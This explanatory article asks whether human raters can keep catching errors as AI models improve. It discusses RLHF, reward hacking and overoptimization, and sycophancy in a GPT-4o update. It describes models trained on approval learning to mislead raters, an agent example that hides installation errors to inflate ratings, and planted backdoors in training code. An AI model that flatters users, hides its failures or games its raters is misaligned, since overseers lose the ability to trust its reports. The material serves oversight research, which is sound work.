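# Whether human raters can still catch wrong and misleading answers as AI models grow more capable

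## What do human raters do, and what would it mean for them to lose the ability to detect errors?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and then from judgements of their own answers. Many of those judgements come from raters, people who judge a model's output for training or evaluation. Developers rely on raters because computers have no formula for checking much of what developers want from a model, such as sound advice or a fair summary. The method works only as far as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Models now attempt work that many of their raters could not do themselves, so researchers have asked whether raters still notice wrong answers, and whether a model that learns from their approval will learn to produce answers that only look right.

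### From ratings to a trained model

Approval training means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they have the first model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step because paying people to score every answer would cost too much.

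A rater may give a single answer a mark from 1 to 5, but developers more often ask which of two answers is better, and by how much. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that raters could not declare a tie, and then reduced each judgement to a win or loss for training. According to Lambert, developers like comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Much of the dispute is about whether that stays true as models improve. A comparison also identifies only the better of the two answers, and both may be wrong.

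The reward model turns these wins and losses into numbers. It gives each answer a score r, and training makes the following quantity small, averaged over all the pairs that raters have judged:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The value σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the winner. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the score only to the extent that raters prefer correct answers.

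In the last step developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since a model that chases the score without restraint can end up writing nonsense. If p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows quickly with the answer's score. Real training only approximates this, but it also selects for high scores.

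The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a variant called direct preference optimization, which trains the model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests, so raters matter most for tasks that a computer can't check.

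### Who rates

Crowd workers still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 says the company hires them through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Hiring professionals to do such work has also become a large industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The workers described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and people who have just finished advanced degrees.

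Human raters judge different things. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about people who train the models that may replace them, a writer identified by the pseudonym Katya describes two Mercor jobs. In one, Katya spent hours on each task, writing questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. In the other, Katya scored conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, which a rater could do perfectly without catching a factual error.

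Users also rate answers when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and other models can act as raters too. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgement by a leading model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, the textbook describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and model-made data as less noisy but more biased. That rule needs some caution because, although raters' random mistakes largely average out over many comparisons, Lambert also lists human biases that do not, including preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. A reward model can learn these biases as easily as it learns other patterns.

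### Correctness, the rating and the proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that everyday talk about "feedback" treats as one. True correctness is the verdict developers would want if cost were no object. It must be established independently of the rater, for example by full tests or by experts without a time limit. The human rating is one person's judgment, usually made in minutes. The trained proxy is the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. In the paper's programming task, a program was truly correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The human rating came from a student who had ten minutes with the program, and the proxy checked only the two simplest tests.

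People can usually see when the proxy differs from the human rating. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that was trained to maximise a simple automatic score and wrote summaries people could barely read. But when the human ratings themselves are wrong, looking at more outputs in the same way does not help, because the raters are the ones making the mistake.

Much of the quantitative work concerns only the proxy. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), trained models against reward models of different sizes and compared the proxy's scores with those of a fixed "gold" reward model. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of the distance the model has moved from its starting point, and then declines. During the decline, which researchers call overoptimization,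 the proxy's score still climbs while true reward falls. The gold model stood in for human annotators, so the curve shows how a proxy drifts from its raters but doesn't measure how far the raters are from the truth.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had received favourable ratings from users but that the company later judged to have made the model worse. The updated model was sycophantic; it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released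 the update because of the users' approval, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout. The update included several other changes, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause.

### Four outcomes and what to count

If a rater simply accepts or rejects each output, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater accepts** | Correct approval | False approval |
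| **Rater rejects** | Wrongful rejection | Caught error |

Several rates can be calculated from this table, and their denominators differ. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters accept. The false-approval rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that they accept (papers call it the false positive rate). The wrongful-rejection rate is the share of *correct* outputs that they reject. The overall error rate counts both kinds of mistake as a share of all outputs. Users of approved work care most about a different rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong.

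The rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weaker model is right 60% of the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A stronger model is right 90% of the time. Raters again accept 90% of its right answers, but its mistakes are harder to spot and they accept 60% of those. For 100 answers from each model, these invented figures give:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
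|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 54 | 81 |
| Wrongful rejections | 6 | 9 |
| False approvals | 12 | 6 |
| Caught errors | 28 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 66% | 87% |
| False-approval rate | 30% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 18% | 15% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 18% | 7% |

The raters miss errors at twice the old rate, yet anyone who uses only approved answers is much better off, entirely because the model improved. If the raters had accepted all ten of the stronger model's wrong answers, 11% of the approved answers would be wrong. That is still better than the result with the weaker model, but slightly worse than using the stronger model's answers with no rater. So neither better approved answers nor a lower overall error rate is evidence that the checking works. The overall error rate falls here mainly because the raters see fewer wrong answers.

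For someone deciding whether to rely on the stronger model's approved answers today, the most relevant figure is the 7% of them that are wrong. The 60% approval rate for its wrong answers matters for what happens next, especially in training. Raters approve 90% of right answers from either model, but they approve 30% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 60% of the stronger model's. The advantage of being right therefore shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30. The raters' rejections also become a poor guide to what needs fixing, since 28 of the weaker model's 34 rejected answers are wrong, compared with 4 of the stronger model's 13.

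People also give stronger models harder work. If the stronger model answered only 60% of these harder questions correctly, and the raters behaved as before, 31% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with the 18% that were wrong when the weaker model had the same accuracy. A high false-approval rate does far more damage on such questions than on ones the model nearly always gets right.

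That rate can rise even if a model has not become more persuasive, because a stronger model fails mostly on hard questions, where raters would struggle to judge anyone's answer. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on questions that both of the models they compared got wrong.

Counting errors also treats them all alike, so a misspelt name and a tenfold error in a drug dose each count as one false approval. In the example, 12 wrong answers per hundred get past the weaker model's raters and 6 get past the stronger model's, so the stronger model does less total harm unless its undetected errors are on average more than twice as harmful. They could be, because how hard an error is to see has no fixed relation to how much damage it does. Unlike an accept-or-reject verdict, some rating schemes do record importance. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing a rubric, a list of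 criteria for marking one particular answer, in which each criterion carries a weight and omitting a critical fact or safety check invalidates the whole answer.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

Some wrong answers mislead raters by accident. The model has the facts wrong but writes fluently, and the rater does not know enough to notice the error. This can happen with any fluent author, even if nothing in the model's training encouraged it.

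Other errors are common because training has favoured them. Suppose a model can fail a hard question in two ways: with an argument that contradicts itself, or with a consistent argument built on an invented quotation. Raters reject the contradiction but often accept the quotation, so the reward model learns to score the quotation higher. If the two errors were equally likely before training, the score gap is one point, and β is 0.5, then the formula for the ideal result of training makes the invented quotation about seven times as likely as the contradiction. This can happen without the model or its developer aiming to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended, and tested for it by comparing raters' verdicts before and after approval training.

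Deception in the strict sense involves an aim to mislead. In most experiments so far, researchers have supplied that aim by instructing a model to mislead people or training it to write flawed code whenever a hidden trigger appears. A model might also develop such an aim without anyone planting it, which is a separate subject with its own literature.

A rater who looks at one wrong answer cannot tell whether the error was accidental, favoured by training, or planted to deceive. The question of whether raters are losing the ability to detect errors mainly concerns the first two kinds, since both can arise in ordinary development without anyone intending harm. Tools made to detect planted deception may be of little use against them. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.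 It did little better than guessing on errors from the model they had trained for approval.

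## Why might checking fall behind as models improve?

People argued that raters would lose the ability to catch errors long before anyone could test the idea on capable models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models come to produce work that their raters could not have produced.
2. Obvious errors disappear first, so the errors that remain are the ones raters miss.
3. Approval training favours whatever raises approval, whether or not it makes answers more correct.
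4. Raters improve more slowly than models do.

Raters might still cope even if all four claims are true. Slow improvement matters only if work becomes harder to check as it becomes harder to produce, and optimists deny that this usually happens.

### Work that raters could not produce

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on the skills that AI research needs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. A skilled programmer could still do that work, but a rater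 with ten minutes, like the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment, could not. So a capability gap between raters and a model can open long before the model surpasses the best human experts.

Models have also produced mathematical results that no person had found. According to the website of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its AI had autonomously found proofs for nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

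Progress is slower on matters of judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can mark the answers, so the gap has grown fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers depend least on human raters. The first premise is weaker for advice, strategy or philosophy, at least for now.

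### The errors that remain

The best direct test of the second premise used AI checkers instead of people. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge samples of one another's answers without seeing the solutions. Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

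Harder problems explain little of this difference. Zhou and colleagues compared models on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and found no clear link between a problem's difficulty and how often checkers rejected wrong answers to it. Weak and strong models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models contradicted themselves, which checkers could notice. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

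These checkers were all models, and newer models have since overtaken them. People may also notice different things than models do. Most of the work that raters judge lacks the definite answers these problems had.

### What approval selects for

A toy model shows what happens when a rater responds partly to quality and partly to other things. Suppose a rater gives each answer the score

score = w × quality + appeal

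Quality is what the developer wants. Appeal is everything else that influences the rater, such as fluency or a confident tone. The weight w measures how well the rater can see quality. Quality and appeal vary independently from answer to answer, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model writes 16 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

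The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. Here that gain divides between the two ingredients:

gain in quality = 1.77 × w / √(w² + 1)

gain in appeal = 1.77 / √(w² + 1)

| Weight on quality (w) | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 |

When w falls from 1 to 0.5, selection still raises quality, but by less, and it raises appeal by more. Choosing from more answers can make up for a worse rater. With w at 0.5 and 1,000 answers to choose from, quality rises by about 1.45, which is more than the better rater achieved with 16. So a developer could see answers improve for years while raters grew steadily worse at judging them.

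That reassuring result assumes that quality and appeal are independent, which fails if making an answer appealing takes effort away from making it right. With w at 0.5 and a correlation of −0.6 between quality and appeal, keeping the best-scoring of 16 answers lowers quality by about 0.22. The result also depends on the bell curve. If a few answers had extreme appeal while quality stayed within its usual range, selecting from a very large batch would favour those answers almost regardless of quality, and the gain in quality would shrink towards zero. The calculation also holds w fixed, but w would fall as AI models improve if the argument about declining raters is right. Approval training adjusts a model instead of picking from a batch of drafts, but it selects on the same kind of score.

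### Whether raters can keep up

People's abilities do not double every few months, but developers can improve checking by hiring specialists, allowing more time, or supplying tests and AI assistants. The fourth premise therefore has to hold for raters with all the help they get, which makes it much less certain.

Zhou and colleagues found that better checkers helped least when problems were hard or answers came from strong models. On problems of medium difficulty, checkers that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, however, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, when guessing would give 50%. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a far smaller checker did.

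Jan Leike, who helped develop RLHF and now works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), describes a similar difficulty in practice in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that people can still read and understand models' outputs, which he calls working "on easy mode". Even so, he reports that Anthropic's research on helping people supervise models had made little progress on hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear right answers, despite focusing on them for much of 2025.

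Even organisations that specialise in measurement are finding it harder to keep up. As Cotra points out, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the available tasks, and the human completion times for many of the longest ones were only estimates. This shortage of hard tests would exist even if every individual answer were easy to mark.

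### Is checking easier than producing?

The main objection is that raters don't need to be as capable as a model to judge its answers. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which was about OpenAI's plans at the time, Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields. Spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning, and shoppers who couldn't build a phone can tell which of two is better. Employers can judge their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do. If this holds for AI, people can supervise models more capable than themselves, especially with help from similarly capable models.

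Leike's most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors spend perhaps 1,000 hours on a paper and its reviewers spend about 12 hours in total, yet in an experiment, duplicate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which makes the 77% less impressive than it looks. Committees can also agree because they share a mistake, so agreement does not measure how many errors they caught.

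The objection is strongest where a check is complete, meaning that any work that passes must be right, however clever or dishonest its author. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering the original pair from the result is practically impossible, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the everyday example of a sudoku, which takes time to solve and almost none to check. Checks are also complete for computer-checked formal proofs and for programs with tests for everything they must do, though someone still has to make sure that the theorem or the tests express what people wanted.

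*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from difficult, open-ended mathematics. It had three models write solutions and then judge their own steps. Human annotators determined which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would be right about every correct step and wrong about every faulty one. The result is therefore weak evidence of checking ability, since it shows only that the models rejected more faulty steps than correct ones.

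Checking can also require re-solving the problem, in which case the checker gets little benefit from seeing an answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their AI checkers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they had to judge. In 39% of the cases where a checker wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wentworth argues that the familiar mathematical examples come from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easier for problems outside that class. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide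 for every possible program whether it will halt.

Commenters replied that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest possible case of checking. A client can insist on a program simple enough to follow, or on a proof that it halts, and reject anything else. Another example from the discussion is a number with exactly two prime factors, which a computer can make by multiplying two primes. Checking someone else's large number could require factoring it, which may be infeasible, but checking is easy if the author also supplies the two primes. So how easy an answer is to check depends partly on what the author supplies with it.

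This reply has limits too. Reviewers can easily confirm that a program has a particular security hole once someone points to it, but it is much harder to confirm that the program has no holes, which is what a buyer wants to know. One commenter noted that an AI could keep finding holes and programmers could keep fixing them without anyone learning when the last one was gone. The optimists answered that reviewers need only a reasonable chance of catching faults. That may be enough for ordinary purchases, but it is much less reassuring for work in which one missed fault could do great damage.

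### Where checking fails

Some flaws leave no trace that a reviewer would think to look for. Leike's 2022 essay gives the example of a malicious AI that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know about this trick could read the training code and see nothing wrong. If a suspicious program is too dangerous to run, the reviewer also loses the most useful check that programmers have. Leike says that rewriting the program may then take less work than finding the flaw.

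In other cases the reviewer lacks the context to judge. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that most household goods are worse than they should be in ways buyers never notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. The comments discuss a company where 100 people each build one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. When the launch fails, the person who made one connector still cannot tell whether that part was to blame. Inspecting the connector more carefully would not supply the missing information.

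Some effects of an answer also appear only after a rater has judged it. Leike considers an AI that designs a drug using an understanding of biology it cannot explain to people. A clinical trial might show that the drug works but end too soon to reveal a slow side effect. Someone who asks for career advice may not learn for years whether it was good, and by then the model will already have been trained on their thumbs-up.

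Wentworth thinks failures like these are normal and are the main reason delegating safety research to AI would usually go badly, because people don't know what they should pay attention to. Some readers of the essay disagreed, saying that a shopper doesn't need the best possible kettle and that popular products often contain more good ideas than their buyers realise. Both sides rely on impressions of consumer goods, which are weak evidence about AI. Asking which properties of a piece of work a rater can check is more useful. Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction of this kind within alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Experiments leave results that others can examine, while the only check available for conceptual work is often that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

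### When raters see only part of what happened

Researchers have proved a general result for only one kind of failure, the kind caused by missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who are competent and know what they want but see only part of what an AI agent did. They form a belief about the rest and judge the agent's work by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF does not account for the difference between what happened and what raters think happened, so it trains the agent to do what looks best to them.

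Call the true average value of an agent's behaviour J, and its average value in the raters' eyes J_obs. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If no behaviour is both truly best and best-looking, the best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the best-looking behaviour. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation, in which the agent scores better by making raters overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop raters underestimating it. The theorem assumes that a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, and that the ideal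 agent has learned from unlimited comparisons.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a piece of software called CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. A silent log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt at all. Say that installation works half the time, that success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −1.2 and skipping 0, and that a rater who sees a silent log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%. These invented values give:

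| What the agent does | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, showing errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.12 |

Training would teach the agent to hide errors, even though nobody gave it the goal of deceiving. Showing errors would score better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In small simulations of this example, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

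Making raters more suspicious does not solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no log output, and a rater who distrusts this teaches the agent to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. The researchers also tried adjusting the training to account for what raters could and could not see. When the raters' beliefs were known exactly, the adjusted method found the best behaviour in three of four tests where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the raters' choices did not contain enough information to identify what they wanted.

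The theorem shows that the incentive exists for weak and strong agents alike, and the loss may be tiny. For the theorem to support the argument that checking falls behind as models improve, more capable agents must do more that their raters cannot see. That seems likely for agents that work for hours with many tools, but it needs its own evidence.

### What each side expects

Paul Christiano, who also helped develop RLHF, described the pessimistic outcome in *What failure looks like* (2019). Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and trial and error works best on what people can measure. Christiano expected that for a while people would notice when a measure went wrong and repair it. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to repair by unaided reasoning, perhaps without a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone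 wrong. Christiano is still confident about checking in general, and Wentworth's 2024 essay criticizes that confidence.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that if models care mainly about scoring well, they will do good work only where people can easily verify it. On safety problems where people can't, they will produce "Potemkin work", which only looks good.

If checking does fall behind as models improve, raters given the same questions and the same time should accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers. Training a model on rater approval should raise its approval rate more than its correctness, and the false-approval rate should rise too. More time would help only modestly, because raters would not know where to look for errors. The effect should be largest when raters can't see part of the work or when its results come late.

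Leike thinks raters who can run the code, consult sources and use AI critics should keep catching errors, even in work they could not have done themselves. Training on their judgements should then make answers more correct as well as more popular. Leike does not expect raters without help to keep catching errors indefinitely. In the 2022 essay, he accepts that models will at some point learn to fool their human evaluators, and his optimism depends on using AI to improve evaluation before that happens.

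## How many errors do expert reviewers and auditors catch when errors are planted?

Claims that raters are losing the ability to catch errors should be judged against how well people catch errors in their peers' work, not against perfect detection. Journals, accounting firms and software companies have long asked people to check the work of others with similar skills. To measure how well these reviewers do, researchers plant known mistakes in a piece of work and count how many the reviewers report. Ordinary review doesn't allow such a count, because no one knows in advance where the mistakes are. Reviewers in the classic experiments faced no capability gap, so they missed errors for other reasons.

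### Journal reviewers

Much of the evidence on peer review comes from the BMJ, a British medical journal. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. Some reviewers received the paper in the usual way and did not know they were in an experiment. Together with a similar group who did know, they averaged 1.9 weaknesses, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

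Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training would help. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials and sent the reports to BMJ reviewers several months apart. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

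The reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Training helped slightly, but the effect faded. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the workshop and 3.14 for those given the home-study package. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for each reviewer's starting score and the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*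 (2023), a review of ten trials, reports 3.25 errors found by trained reviewers and 2.7 by untrained ones, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. It adds little independent support because the estimate rests on a single 418-reviewer trial whose figures match the BMJ results for the third paper.

Adding a specialist looks more promising than training generalists. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined two small trials in which journals added a statistical reviewer, and found that the final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations. But the trials scored the quality of the finished papers and did not count the errors caught.

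Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper, and that people may try less hard when they know a paper is only a test. But some reviewers realised that the papers were corrupted versions of published ones and looked harder. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (an average of 2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for later papers probably overstate how well the whole group would have done.

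Reviewers can also miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it. In the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper although they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. One serious flaw can be enough to reject a paper, and this one had nine. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one would be 95%, compared with 29% if there were only one error. So the false-approval rate depends on how many errors a wrong answer contains as well as on how well raters spot them. It could rise simply because a better model makes one mistake where a weaker model made nine.

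### Auditors, spreadsheets and software

In an audit of a company's accounts, junior staff record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which more senior colleagues review. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, report that in earlier experiments reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified tasks.

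Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that junior audit staff were better at identifying mechanical errors (wrong calculations or miscopied numbers) and seniors were better at identifying conceptual ones (misapplied procedures or misread results). The combined findings of one junior and one senior were better than those of two juniors or two seniors.

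*Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found a similar division between seniors and managers, but only when they worked in the industry they specialised in. According to Gold and colleagues, these specialists caught 75% of common industry errors, which is a high rate for this literature. Auditors working outside their specialism did not detect errors effectively. This is some evidence that error detection depends heavily on relevant knowledge, even among people with the same professional training.

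More practice at a particular check may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Coaching Today's Auditors* describes an experiment in which 132 audit seniors reviewed a working paper with three planted errors: swapped invoice details, an expense that belonged partly to another period, and a payment missing from the sample. Auditors with more general experience found more of the errors, but those who had reviewed this type of working paper before found fewer. The researchers tentatively attributed this to overconfidence. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both junior and senior audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgements of errors. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

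People catch a larger share of errors in spreadsheets than in software. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that more than 1,000 participants in nine spreadsheet experiments found 60% of errors on average, while people working alone to inspect program code found 20% to 40%. Detection rates vary widely between errors. In one of the spreadsheet experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. Panko also warns that omissions are especially hard to detect.

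Software companies inspect code in teams to catch more errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, tested this approach with 60 students and a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. The whole gain came from pooling errors that members had already found alone. The meetings turned up no new errors, and one group left out an error that a member had found earlier.

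That gain is smaller than it would be if people missed errors at random. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three people would together find 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found only 83% because people tend to miss the same errors. For example, if individuals caught half of the errors 96% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, one person would find 63% on average and three people would find 83%, matching Panko's results. Adding more people of the same kind would then raise the total slowly, since nearly all the remaining errors would be difficult ones.

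Other research also finds little benefit from discussion. An article in Communications of the ACM cites a study by Votta in which meetings helped reviewers find only 8% more errors. In the audit experiment by Owhoso and colleagues, real teams caught fewer mechanical errors than auditors who worked alone and whose findings the researchers then pooled.

### Estimating what remains

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long report. Reviewers find 8 of them, along with 12 natural errors that the author made. The reviewers have found 40% of the planted errors, and if they are equally good at finding natural ones, those 12 are 40% of the natural total:

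estimated natural total = natural errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

= 12 × 20 / 8 = 30

So an estimated 18 natural errors remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

An estimate based on so few planted errors is imprecise. If reviewers find 8 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 19% to 64%, which puts the total number of natural errors between 19 and 63. The estimate also assumes that the 12 natural errors they reported are all real. Each false alarm among them raises the estimated total by 2.5.

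A larger sample would not fix the more serious problem, which is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, the 12 natural errors they found came from a total of 60, and 48 remain. The editor would still calculate 18. On average,

estimated total ≈ true total × (detection rate for natural errors / detection rate for planted errors)

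Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and a changed sentence may clash with the text around it. Natural errors have also already escaped the author's own checks. But researchers can deliberately make planted errors subtle, in which case the study will overestimate how many errors reviewers miss.

Even if each planted error is as hard to find as a natural error of the same type, the mixture of types can be wrong. Suppose the editor planted ten mechanical and ten conceptual errors:

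| | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical errors | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Conceptual errors | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| All errors treated alike | 20 | 8 | 12 | 30 |

Estimating the types separately gives about 69 natural errors, more than twice the original answer. But this correction needs plenty of planted errors of each type, since the figure of 60 depends on a single catch. It also fails if reviewers find no planted errors of some type, because the formula then divides by zero. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) considered a similar correction for research papers and concluded that it probably would not work yet for this reason.

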